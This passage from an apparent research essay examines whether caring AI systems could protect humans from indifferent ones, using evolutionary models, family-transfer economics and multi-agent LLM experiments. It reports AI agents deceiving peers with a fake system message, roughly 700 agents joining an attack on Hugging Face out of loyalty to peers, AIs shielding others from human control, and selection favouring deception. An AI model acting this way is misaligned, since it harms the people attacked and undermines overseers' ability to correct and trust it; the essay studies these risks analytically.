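The main problem is that an AI can be trustworthy without caring about humans. An indifferent AI that never breaks a contract earns the same reward for honesty and has no humans to support. Caring would give an AI a further advantage only if it showed partners something they could not check otherwise. For example, an AI that feeds people who can never repay it shows that it keeps some commitments even when they are unprofitable. If that won it better terms, indifferent systems would have a selfish reason to feed humans too. But systems that could read one another's code would not need such evidence.

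Commitment can also expose an honest party to cheats. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do. "Moral AI" lets the cooperators commit themselves credibly, so they cooperate where they would otherwise have cheated, but selfish people can still exploit them. Whenever both types exist and there are enough cooperators for some to adopt moral AI, selfish people earn more than cooperators, so selection works against the people who want the technology. A caring AI might avoid this by cooperating only with partners that had made the same commitment.

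Refusing bad deals may also do more to change others' behaviour than offering good ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) adds AI agents to a population playing a game in which proposers make offers to receivers. When selection is strong (small differences in success largely decide which strategies spread), AI proposers fail to promote fairness, and AI receivers promote it only in large numbers. When selection is weak, a few AI agents are enough. A caring minority might therefore achieve more by refusing to trade with systems that harm humans than by setting a good example, but in a highly competitive economy it might be too small for either to work.

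### Rewards for helping humans

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a world in which AI systems benefit from helping humans because humans repair them. Copies of an AI share code and hardware, so one failure can hit all of them at once. A failure occurs with probability p in each AI generation. In normal times, a copy that serves humans gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to reproduce. After a failure, humans restore the copies that served them.

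Suppose humans always identify these copies correctly and AI systems cannot restore themselves. If a fraction f of an AI's copies serve humans, its long-run growth rate is a constant plus

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf).

Long-run growth is highest when the share of an AI's copies serving humans is f = p/c, where p is the chance of a failure and c is the cost of the service. If failures have a 5 per cent chance and service costs 10 per cent, selection favours an AI with half its copies serving humans. An AI with no copies serving humans would grow faster at first but disappear at the first failure. Selection can therefore favour helping humans even if the AI systems have no concern for them.

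The result depends on humans rewarding only the AI systems that help them. If help makes humans richer and they then repair all AI systems, selfish systems benefit as much as helpful ones. The incentive to help also weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost, selection favours giving no help once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as much as humans can restore them. Humans may also stop judging AI systems, because judging takes effort and others share the benefits.

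Even when selection favours some help for humans, it may be too little for them to survive. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions and different random failures. In 52 per cent of them, help reached the level humans needed within ten human generations, because the human population grew fast enough to become sufficiently useful to the AI systems. Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the underlying quantities are hard to estimate.

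Dependents cannot repair anything, so they could not provide this reward. Caring AI systems might provide it instead by insuring one another. An insurance club that restored only members that supported humans would give even an indifferent AI a reason to do so, as long as that AI could not get similar insurance elsewhere for less. Ordinary insurers would not require their customers to support humans, so the club would probably have to subsidise its members.

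Such rewards also encourage deception. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that if usefulness and deception both help AI systems to reproduce, both will evolve. It suggests tying reproduction to objective tests instead of human judgment. An insurance club would have to check how humans were actually living, since its members would have a reason to exaggerate how much they had helped.

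### When caring systems stop caring

Caring systems may also keep their wealth but lose their concern for humans. Suppose that 1 per cent of caring wealth passes to indifferent successors each year. The caring share of wealth then falls from 10 to about 6 per cent in 50 years, even if supporting humans costs nothing. Changes in the other direction could stop the decline. If 0.1 per cent of indifferent wealth also became caring each year, the caring share would settle at about 9 per cent, whatever its starting level. But if caring is expensive, losing it is likely to be more common than gaining it.

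Preventing such drift can also put a caring AI at a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that it has to check that each new version still cares, while rivals that don't mind what their successors value can skip this work. In the theory of self-designing AI systems, long-run success depends on how well an AI's descendants can design successful descendants of their own. An AI that accepts only caring successors has fewer designs to choose from. Distance makes checking harder. Millidge imagines a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light years away, which would exchange only a few thoughts with its maker over billions of years. An AI that expected the probe's values to diverge might not send it, leaving that galaxy to less careful rivals.

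Some AI systems may act as if they care about humans only because doing so has been useful. A commenter on Millidge's talk distinguishes valuing friendship for its own sake from being friendly out of habit. People quickly drop habits that stop being useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts when they grow up. An AI that had learned to treat humans well because doing so was useful might change just as quickly once doing so no longer helped it. Until then, it might behave the same way as an AI that does care.

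Owners could also remove an AI's concern for humans deliberately. A company that noticed 5 per cent of its AI's returns going to humans could retrain it, and a single update could change every copy at once. If humans or their governments still controlled which systems companies could run, they could forbid such retraining. But Lo and Zhao show how quickly the effects of such control can fade after it ends. If helping humans uses 5 per cent of an AI's resources in each generation and brings no reward, the size of a fully helpful AI relative to a selfish one falls to about 7.7 per cent of its starting value within 50 AI generations, which is about one human generation in their example. This is a steeper fall than in the first growth calculation, where the ratio fell only to 61 per cent, because the AI here gives up 5 per cent of everything it could use to reproduce, rather than 5 per cent of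 its returns.

The decline can be much slower if humans still reward some of the help. In three simulated cases of this kind, an average of at least 87 per cent of AI behaviour was still helpful during the first human generation after humans lost control. In the long run, selection reduced this to between 20 and 48 per cent, levels that took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to approach. People living a few decades after the loss of control might therefore see mostly helpful AI systems and wrongly conclude that their position was secure.

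## Evidence from human families: survey data and laboratory experiments

Gifts restrain a selfish agent only if the giver adjusts them closely to what everyone earns. Becker thought that parents did this, and economists have since checked his idea with surveys of real families and with games played for money. (Numbers without a source are again illustrative.)

### The dollar-for-dollar test

*Testing Parental Altruism* (McGarry, 2000) gives an example that leads to the sharpest test. A parent has an income of $200, an adult child has $50, and the parent gives the child $50, so they consume $150 and $100. Now suppose the parent earns $1 less and the child $1 more. If the gift stayed at $50, they would consume $149 and $101. The parent could have chosen that split before by giving $51, but didn't. A parent who cares only about what each of them consumes will therefore cut the gift to $49 to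 restore the original split.

By the same reasoning, if $1 of income moves from the child to the parent instead, the gift should rise by exactly $1, however much or little the parent cares, as long as the parent gives something. The rotten kid theorem depends on this dollar-for-dollar adjustment, because a child who takes a dollar from a parent gains nothing only if the next gift is a dollar smaller.

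Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, ran this test on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that keeps following children after they leave home. They compared gifts across families with different incomes, looking only at parents who gave. Their method accounts for differences in how much parents care, which a survey cannot observe. Otherwise the comparison would mislead, because a poor parent who gives anything probably cares more than a rich one who gives the same amount. They found that moving a dollar from child to parent raised the gift by less than 13 cents.

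In *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, Altonji and Villanueva (2003) split that figure into two parts. The parent's gift rises by about 5 cents for each extra dollar the parent earns, and falls by about 8 cents for each extra dollar the child earns. If parents react in the same way when the child has caused the change, an action that cost the parent $1 would reduce the gift by 5 cents, plus 8 cents for every dollar the child made from it. A selfish child would then come out ahead if the action brought in more than about 5.4 cents, whereas under Becker's theorem it would have to bring in more than $1.

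These estimates cover only the 20 per cent of children who received a gift in a given year. Most of the others had no current gift to lose, though they might have hoped for a later gift or an inheritance.

The incentive is still weak over a lifetime. Altonji and Villanueva estimate that parents pass on about 4 cents of each extra dollar of lifetime resources to their adult children, roughly half in gifts and half in bequests. A child who cost a parent $100,000 would therefore reduce what the parent passed on by about $4,000, and any siblings would share that loss. By a cruder estimate, parents spend about five times as much of an extra dollar on raising their children and sending them to college. Most parental giving therefore happens before parents can see how their children behave as adults, which is too early to reward good behaviour.

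### Whether parents are saving for later gifts

McGarry thinks the dollar-for-dollar test is too strict. A child who earns little this year will probably earn little in later years too. A parent who realises this will want to save some money for future gifts, so today's gift rises by less than a dollar even if the parent is as altruistic as Becker supposed. Altonji and colleagues tried to account for this by including estimates of each person's long-run income, but McGarry argues that parents may revise their expectations every year in ways that such estimates miss.

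This objection is correct in principle, but it can probably explain only part of the gap. Suppose a parent and a child each have ten years to live, and the parent wants both to consume the same amount every year. The parent gains $1 once. The child loses $1 this year and, as the parent correctly foresees, another $1 in each of the next nine years. Together they have $9 less to spend over 20 person-years, so each must consume 45 cents less per year. Since the child's income has fallen by $1, the parent gives 55 cents more this year. If the child had 40 years left and the parent 20, the gift would rise by 35 cents. Even in this extreme case, where the parent treats one bad year as permanent, the increase is almost three times the estimate.

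McGarry also looked for signs that parents learn in this way, using a survey of Americans born between 1931 and 1941. In the 6,626 families who took part in both 1992 and 1994, about 13 per cent of children received money in a given wave, but only 5.5 per cent received it in both. The size of the gift depended on the child's earlier income as well as current income, as expected if parents use past income to predict future income. McGarry's later paper, *Dynamic aspects of family transfers* (2016), followed gifts over 17 years and found that parents tend to give more when a child's income drops temporarily. Job loss and divorce strongly predicted a gift.

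So parents seem to insure their children against bad luck, at least in part. The theorem also requires them to give less to a child who grew richer at the family's expense, and to reduce what they give by about the right amount. Insurance alone can make matters worse, because a parent who can't tell bad luck from idleness faces Buchanan's dilemma.

### Whether relatives consume from a common pool

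Surveys may miss some gifts, such as a parent paying a child's rent. An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (1992), avoids this problem by looking at what relatives consume. Suppose a parent earns 150, a child earns 50, and the parent wants them to consume equally. Each then consumes 100, and would still consume 100 if they earned 140 and 60 instead. A household's consumption should therefore depend on the whole family's income and not on who earned it.

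Altonji and colleagues strongly reject this. In the American families they studied, members with more money consumed more. They found the same result for rich parents with poor children in the 1989 version of the paper, so parents being too poor to give does not fully explain it. Relatives' resources had at most a modest effect on a household's consumption once the economists accounted for the tendency of people with rich relatives to have good prospects of their own.

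*Is the Japanese Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* uses food budgets to test whether Japanese families pool their income when two adult generations live together. When the older generation brings in more of the income, the household spends more of its food budget on cereal, seafood and vegetables, which older people prefer. So even in families that live together, which might seem more likely to pool their income, the person who earns the money has some say over how the family uses it. This looks more like bargaining than a single altruist dividing up the total.

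### Gifts as payment for attention

Parents may also give because they want something in return, such as visits, phone calls or help around the house. In McGarry's description of this exchange model, the parent buys the child's time. A child who earns more charges more for it, so the parent buys less. If a child earning $20 an hour sells five hours, the parent pays $100. If the child later earns $40 an hour, the parent might buy three hours for $120 or two for $80. The gift can therefore rise or fall as the child's income rises, whereas an altruistic parent always gives less to a richer child.

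In 1987 the economist Donald Cox found that richer recipients received larger gifts, which seemed to rule out altruism. McGarry explains that this was probably a mistake, because Cox could not control properly for the parents' income, and well-off children tend to have well-off parents, who give more. Later studies with better data on both generations mostly found that parents give more to poorer children, which fits either account.

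*The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) argues that parents also use bequests to pay for their children's attention, by keeping wealth in a form they can leave to others and letting their children compete for it. Contact, measured by visits and telephone calls, was more frequent when parents had more wealth to bequeath, but only in families with at least two children. The paper's explanation is that parents can credibly threaten to disinherit a child only if they have another child to leave the money to. Similarly, a caring AI might have more leverage if it could support either of two indifferent neighbours than if it had only one neighbour.

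However, several studies that Altonji and Villanueva cite find that American parents usually divide their estates equally. An altruist would leave more to the poorer child. A parent who was buying attention would seem to have reason to leave more to the attentive child, but might still divide the estate equally, because if the threat of disinheritance works, every child is attentive and the parent never has to carry it out.

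Direct evidence of payment is mixed. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, in *The Effects of Income and Wealth on Time and Money Transfers*, found little sign that American children trade time for money. For example, children who live far away spend much less time helping their parents but do not receive much less money from them. In Europe, *Is it true love?* rejects pure altruism in favour of exchange, both for the money parents give and for the time children give. *Caring for dependent parents* (2017) uses the same European survey and concludes that children look after elderly parents out of moderate altruism in some regions and because of a family norm in others. Arrondel and Masson (2006) review this research in *Altruism, exchange or indirect reciprocity*. They conclude that the standard models of both altruism and exchange fail in developed countries, and stress that people's motives for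 giving differ widely and change over their lives.

The motive for giving matters because it determines what a selfish recipient has reason to do. Becker's selfish son looks after his sister's income unasked. A son whose parents pay him for phone calls will call them, but he may still take his sister's money. To stop him, the parents would have to notice the theft and make their payments conditional on his leaving her alone. Exchange therefore works like the bargains discussed earlier, in which a caring AI has to name each thing it wants and check that it gets it. A caring AI that gave in exchange for specific services could not count on the wider protection that the theorem predicts.

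### Family games played for money

Surveys show what families did but not what else a child could have done, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter sets the choices. In *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004) had parents and children play a public good game, in which each player divides money between a private account and a group account. Money in the group account earns more for the group as a whole but less for the person who put it there. A selfish child who expected the parents to even out the family's winnings afterwards would put everything into the group account.

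Parents and children both contributed more in groups with their relatives than in groups with strangers, but the children contributed less than the amount that would have maximised the family's income. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, which describes a 1997 version of the study, also reports that children gave less than parents and that their contributions generally fell as they repeated the game.

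Molina, Ferrer and colleagues later ran a similar game with 55 families in Zaragoza, Spain, reported in *Intergenerational cooperation within the household*. Each family sent a teenager aged 17 to 19, a parent and a grandparent. They played ten rounds with their own family, ten with strangers from the same three generations, and ten in random groups. In each round, every player received 10 units and chose how many to put into a group account. The experimenters multiplied the total in the account by 1.5 and divided it equally among the three players. Each unit contributed returned 1.5 units to the group but only half a unit to the contributor. Players would earn 15 units each if everyone contributed everything, compared with 10 each if nobody contributed.

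Teenagers contributed an average of 5.05 units, parents 6.21 and grandparents 5.95. All three generations gave more when they played with their own family. The difference was largest for teenagers, who gave about as much as the older players when playing with their own family but less than them in the other groups.

Neither result shows much about why relatives cooperate. One difficulty is that families can redistribute their winnings as soon as they leave the laboratory, which Munro (2015) calls the "undoing problem" in *Intra-household Experiments*. A teenager who contributes a lot may be fond of her grandmother, or may expect her grandmother to share. Low contributions are easier to interpret. A selfish child who was sure that the parents would share out the winnings would gain by contributing, so the children in the American study either did not expect this or did not think that far ahead.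 They may also have guessed that nobody would bother to share out such small sums.

Ehmke, Schroeter and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Behavioral Elements of Household Food Negotiation to Childhood Overweight and Obesity*, gave children a more direct way to help or hurt a parent. They recruited 50 mothers in Laramie, Wyoming, each with a child aged eight to ten. In each of four rounds, the mother received 25 tokens worth 5 cents each and had to give the child at least five. The child could then accept the split, spend a token to reward the mother with four more, or spend a token to punish her by taking four away. Mothers received their earnings in cash, while the children could spend theirs only in a shop stocked with junk food.

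A reward therefore made the pair three tokens richer, and a punishment made them five tokens poorer. Children trying to maximise joint earnings would have spent their tokens on rewards, but only eight of the 50 ever did. Only six left their mother's tokens alone throughout, as purely selfish players would in a game with a known end. So at least 36 must have punished their mothers at some point.

When a child punished the mother in one round, she generally passed over more tokens in the next, though the effect was not statistically significant in the third round. Ehmke and colleagues count this as evidence against the rotten kid theorem. The test is imperfect because the child moves last in every round, whereas in the theorem the parent does. But the mothers had three chances to respond to bad behaviour with a smaller gift, and they generally responded with a larger one, which made their children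 more like the lambs that blackmail their mothers by bleating than like Becker's rotten kid.

The mothers may have had other motives. They were generous even when the children could not retaliate, giving away 59 per cent of their tokens in a separate game. With $1.25 at stake, many may have cared more about avoiding an argument than about teaching their children to respond to incentives, and some may have disliked paying for junk food. An eight-year-old may also not see that helping her mother now could benefit her later.

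Adults do not do much better. Munro's 2018 survey of household experiments lists inefficient decisions first among the recurring results. They recur even though two biases Munro points out should make families look more cooperative than they are. Couples in stable, happy relationships are probably more likely to volunteer, and people tend to behave better when researchers are watching. Larger households may find cooperation harder still. Molina and colleagues cite research from Burkina Faso in which monogamous households' spending was consistent with efficient cooperation, but polygamous households' spending was not.

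### From parents to caring AI systems

In the earlier example where the caring AI valued everyone equally, an indifferent AI that seized the humans' income gained 6 units and lost 8 in gifts. Suppose instead that the caring AI reacted to income as American parents seem to, cutting its gift by 8 cents for every extra dollar the recipient had. The indifferent AI would then lose only about half a unit in gifts, so it would seize the income. This ignores any further cut the caring AI made to help the humans. Even large gifts would not protect humans if the giver barely adjusted them when the recipient's income changed.

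A caring AI could calculate the right gifts from everyone's income and have a program pay them, while parents have to rely on rough impressions and may find it painful to cut off a child. The 13-cent estimate therefore shows what human givers achieve, not the most that gifts can achieve. The human evidence would be more worrying if the AI had learned generosity from human examples, because it might then give early, divide equally and reward whoever complained.

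The recipients would differ too. An indifferent AI might be much better than a child at foreseeing how a giver will respond, which would make the theorem's prediction more likely to hold if the giver responded as the theorem requires. But it would also discover sooner that it can gain by punishing a soft-hearted giver. And it would lack the affection, sense of duty and shared history that Munro thinks set families apart from other groups. Zaragoza's teenagers gave more to their own relatives than to strangers, and some of that difference may come from love. An indifferent AI would have only incentives to make it cooperate with a caring one, and the family experiments did not test the effect of incentives alone.

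## Evidence from AI agents: whether models show concern and whether it changes others' conduct

Experimenters who study families have to take parents and children as they find them. With AI agents, they can decide how many of the players are generous and watch what the rest do. Their experiments bear on two separate questions: whether AI agents act as if they care about others, and whether one agent's concern changes how indifferent agents behave. (Numbers without a source are again illustrative.)

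### Concern for other AI systems

Becker's giver must care about the selfish agents as well as their victims, so a caring AI could restrain other AI systems with gifts only if it had some concern for them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) act as if they have such concern. The paper defines welfare regard as a tendency to weigh, for others' own sake, the good or harm one might do them, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

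Each model worked in seven realistic settings alongside another AI that might need help. As a manager, the model delegated a coding task to another AI (a subagent), which received abusive comments from a reviewer. As a peer, it saw messages from an agent struggling with a proof. As a coworker, it held places in the queue for a shared computer, and another agent couldn't run anything unless the model gave up some of those places. In other settings, it designed experiments on AI models or monitored conversations between them.

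Averaged across settings, Claude showed welfare regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. Behaviour varied widely within these averages. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted the abused subagent 43 per cent of the time but the struggling peer only 14 per cent, perhaps because a manager feels some responsibility for a subagent. Grok almost never comforted anyone, but it was the most willing to give up its own places in the queue. Such sacrifices would matter more than comfort to humans who need food, since an AI gives up almost nothing by offering kind words.

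As a monitor, Claude could step in to stop one agent abusing another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, the number left unreviewed affected its choice. In those three, Claude always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. An AI that valued others' welfare alongside other goals would behave this way.

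Other results look less like concern for welfare. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. The average gap was at most 13 percentage points, but in some settings the label alone had a larger effect. In one, Claude shared resources 51 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15 per cent of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. A human-caring system with this bias would be most generous to its own family, although the indifferent systems it most needed to restrain might belong to another.

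Claude also helped far more when a peer expressed great distress, which gives an indifferent AI a reason to exaggerate its own. Some recipients tried outright deception. To get a Kimi agent's places in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The models generally recognized such tricks.

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent concern. The models may have been following human manners or a general habit of helpfulness. All the recipients were also AI systems, so the results provide little evidence about concern for humans. In an earlier trust-game experiment that the paper cites, most language models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. That is mildly encouraging, but companies currently train models to serve people, and might not in an economy that AI systems ran for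 themselves.

Concern for AI systems could even work against humans, because an AI that regards shutdown as harmful may try to shield other systems from human control. In 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that they joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues think it is unclear whether the agents cared about one another's welfare or saw themselves as parts of a single swarm. In either case, their willingness to help each other did not protect Hugging Face.

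### Generous agents in mixed groups

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, added unconditionally generous agents to groups of ten that played a public good game. The experimenters tripled all contributions and divided them equally among the group, so each token returned only 0.3 tokens to its contributor in that round. Without generous agents, players began by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one agent that always gave everything almost stopped the decline in the other players' contributions, and adding two turned it into a slight rise.

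The other agents' underlying generosity had not increased. They gave less relative to what they expected from the rest of the group when the group included generous agents. After ten rounds, each agent played once with nine agents from outside its group, and those that had been grouped with generous agents generally gave no more than those that hadn't. The main exception was GPT-4.1, which stayed more cooperative if its group had included two generous agents and everyone's contributions had been public.

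A temporary change in conduct might be enough to protect humans, since gifts and payments also work only while someone can make them. The harder problem is that these generous agents gave the same amount whatever the others did, so an indifferent AI that understood its own interests could take what they gave without changing its conduct.

Models that keep cooperating can also lead others to cooperate less. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) formed groups of five copies of the same model, and each pair played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In some groups, they told two of the five to keep cooperating even after a betrayal. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but less if they were ordinary instruction-following models. All the models were small, so this difference may not hold for stronger ones.

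Agents seem to change others' behaviour more by argument than by example. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two teams of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each team discussed its move before voting on it. A team of unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of them with an agent trained to argue for cooperation raised this to 62.2 per cent, but only to 38 per cent when the trained agent could vote but not give reasons. Some of the effect lasted after the experimenters removed the trained agents. In teams that had contained three of them, cooperation fell from 100 per cent to 82.5 per cent.

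Private trade was harder to influence. In a simulated economy of 100 agents that had to exchange sugar and spice to survive, Hsing and colleagues trained some agents to be altruistic and left the rest neutral. Late in the simulation, 17.9 per cent of dealings between neutral agents ended in a trade when there were no altruists, compared with 9.7 per cent when a fifth of the agents were altruists and 55.3 per cent when half were. When only a fifth were altruists, a neutral agent met too few of them to overcome its bad experiences with other neutral agents.

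Persuasion can also reduce cooperation. An agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation in one group from 62 to 13 per cent. The cooperative agents also had a good argument, because both teams earned more if both cooperated. An indifferent AI, by contrast, gains nothing from sparing humans unless someone rewards it, so a caring AI would have to change the indifferent AI's incentives or find one less focused on its own gain.

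Larger groups may need many more prosocial members. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for selfish agents and for agents concerned for the group, then turned the strategies into programs and mixed them in groups of 4 to 256. In the public good game, welfare collapsed among the Claude and GPT programs when the share of prosocial ones fell to around 40 per cent, while the Gemini programs held up better. When simulated users could copy whichever kind of agent earned more, selfish agents took over groups of 64, as the selection argument implies. *CoopEval* (2026) also found that adaptation pushed out the more cooperative models.

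Altruism does not always help the group, either. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated fisheries with ten agents that started out all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. Groups of larger models lasted longer with an altruistic start when fish bred slowly. But when fish bred quickly, groups of smaller models did better if they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little to feed themselves.

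### Small minorities that change a convention

A much smaller minority can sometimes change what everyone does if the agents' main goal is to act alike. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose a word and score points if their choices match. Once a population has settled on one word, the experimenters add committed agents that always use another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that the share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model.

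The committed share needed to switch a population from one word to another also depends on the two words. Among copies of one DeepSeek model, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair for which 3 per cent could cause the switch in one direction, but the reverse took more than 63 per cent. Some switches were impossible for a committed group of any size. A population could still sometimes make such a switch in two steps, by first adopting a third word. Fewer than a tenth of the two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct one.

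The share of committed agents needed also depends on how many contacts they have. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks where a few hubs had many more contacts than the rest. The median share needed was 3 per cent if the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts.

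The protection of humans might partly be a convention of this kind, if AI systems don't much mind whether their property law covers human owners. But sparing humans often means giving something up, whereas switching words in the naming game doesn't. Suppose AI systems meet in random pairs, and each earns 1 unit if both follow the same rule. A fraction p are committed to a rule that protects human land, while the others follow one that doesn't. An indifferent AI can expect to earn p by following the protective rule and 1 − p by following the other, so it switches only if p is more than one half. If following the protective rule also reduces its earnings by 0.2 units per meeting, p must be more than 0.6.

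The thresholds of 2 or 3 per cent in fully mixed populations therefore depend on how the models happen to choose words. They are not evidence that a tiny minority can give calculating agents a selfish reason to switch. A small minority can provide such a reason when contacts are uneven. If an AI has only four trading partners and three of them insist on the protective rule, it does best to follow that rule, however few AI systems insist on it elsewhere. A caring AI that ran a major exchange or payment system might therefore have far more influence than its share of wealth alone would give it. A hostile AI could use the same position to undermine human property.

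Agents may also change how they talk more than what they do. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that neutral agents that debated with a minority whose opinions were fixed adopted the minority's rhetoric more than its position. Indifferent systems might similarly learn to speak warmly of human welfare while continuing projects that harm people.

### Few model families, many copies

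The number of AI systems that care about humans may depend on a few companies. A million agents might run on copies of five models, and if training made one of those models care about humans, every copy of it would too.

Several studies find that an agent's behaviour depends more on which model it runs on than on which other agents are in its group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of a single model could contribute tokens to a common fund. Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 99.7 per cent, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen 0 per cent. In Gupta and colleagues' fisheries with fast-breeding fish, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in how long groups survived, while the starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2 per cent. Models from the same company also showed similar levels of agreement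 on norms among their agents. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) likewise attributes altruism to the model, because its most altruistic models were altruistic even when they could not exchange messages.

None of these figures measures a model's values directly. GPT-4o, which almost always cooperated in the first of these studies, kept its money about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s public good game. In one game that Willis and colleagues studied, programs written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated in 67 per cent of situations when the model was told to favour the group, and in 9 per cent when it was told to be selfish. Copies of a model might therefore behave quite differently under different owners, but if they care about humans only when their owners ask them to, humans depend on the owners for protection.

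To see how correlated values would affect humans, suppose each kind of AI has a 10 per cent chance of caring about them. If a thousand unrelated systems share all wealth equally, about a hundred will care, and together they will own close to 10 per cent of it. If the systems instead belong to five families of equal wealth, there is a 59 per cent chance that no family cares, a 33 per cent chance that exactly one does (owning a fifth of the wealth), and an 8 per cent chance that two or more do.

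Whether this is worse for humans depends on how much wealth the caring systems must hold. If 1 per cent of all wealth is enough to pay others for restraint, they would almost certainly hold it with a thousand unrelated systems, but only 41 per cent of the time with five families. If they need a quarter of all wealth for gifts, as in an earlier example, they would almost never have enough with a thousand unrelated systems, but would have enough 8 per cent of the time with five families. If all five companies trained their models in the same way and got the same result, there would be a 10 per cent chance that every AI cared and a 90 per cent chance that none did, so partial alignment would never arise.

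Copies that do care have some advantages. They could coordinate more easily than unrelated systems, which might each leave the others to pay for human upkeep. An outsider could also learn about all of them by examining one, which would make their promises easier to believe. But they may have more trouble influencing other model families. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that how far a model conforms to a majority depends on who is in the majority as well as on what the majority says, so a caring family might be most persuasive to copies that already agree with it.

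### An experiment on protecting dependents

None of these experiments includes an altruistic agent protecting a dependent party from indifferent ones. In the mixed groups, the generous agents helped a common pool that also benefited selfish agents, and in the naming game no one is harmed.

Two studies come closer to testing whether AI agents' concern can protect others. *Outraged AI* (2025) lets an AI observer pay to punish a player who divides money unfairly with another, so the observer can act on behalf of a victim. But both players are simulated, so the experiment cannot show whether punishment would make a selfish AI behave better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) puts five agents in charge of a fishery that, in the harshest version, cannot feed them all. The agents readily drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them.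 That reluctance might also protect dependents, but the study did not test this because every agent could fish and vote. Humans in an economy run by AI systems might be able to do neither.

A direct test could use the incomes from the earlier example: 100 for a rich AI, 8 for an indifferent AI and 12 for humans. The indifferent AI decides whether to seize the humans' income, half of which goes to waste if it does. The experimenters assign each group at random to one of six arms and tell the indifferent AI how the rich AI will respond. If the indifferent AI cares only about its own final income, it should behave as follows:

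| Arm | Its income if it spares humans | Its income if it seizes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich AI gives nothing | 8 | 14 | Seizes |
| Rich AI gives only to humans | 8 | 14 | Seizes |
| Rich AI evens out all incomes afterwards | 40 | 38 | Spares |
| Rich AI makes the same gifts beforehand | 40 | 46 | Seizes |
| Rich AI pays 7 units, but only for restraint | 15 | 14 | Spares |
| The two AI systems swap incomes, and the caring one can afford no gift to the other | 100 | 106 | Seizes |

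The main outcome would be how often the indifferent AI seized the humans' income in each arm, compared with the first arm. The experimenters should also record what the humans consumed, what they still owned and how much their protection cost. Real people who make no moves themselves should receive money in proportion to the humans' final consumption, so that the models' choices affect someone.

The first arm would also test whether the supposedly indifferent AI is indifferent. Companies train most models to be considerate to people, so some may spare the humans even when nobody protects them. Repeating the arms with the humans replaced by an account that belongs to nobody would show how much of the restraint came from this training.

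In half the groups, a program could make the rich AI's gifts without sending any messages. In the other half, a language model could make the same gifts and also argue for leaving humans alone. Comparing the two would show how much persuasion adds to the effect of the gifts. Later rounds could let the indifferent AI hide income, threaten harm that brings it no gain, or face three caring systems that share the 100 units. The rich AI could also go bankrupt without warning, to test whether the indifferent AI still leaves humans alone after the gifts stop.

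A thousand runs with one model would mostly show how that model behaves. Hu and colleagues, for example, analysed the choices of 972 agents, but these came from only three models. The experiment would therefore need indifferent agents from as many model families as possible, and versions of each family that its developers had trained to have different goals.
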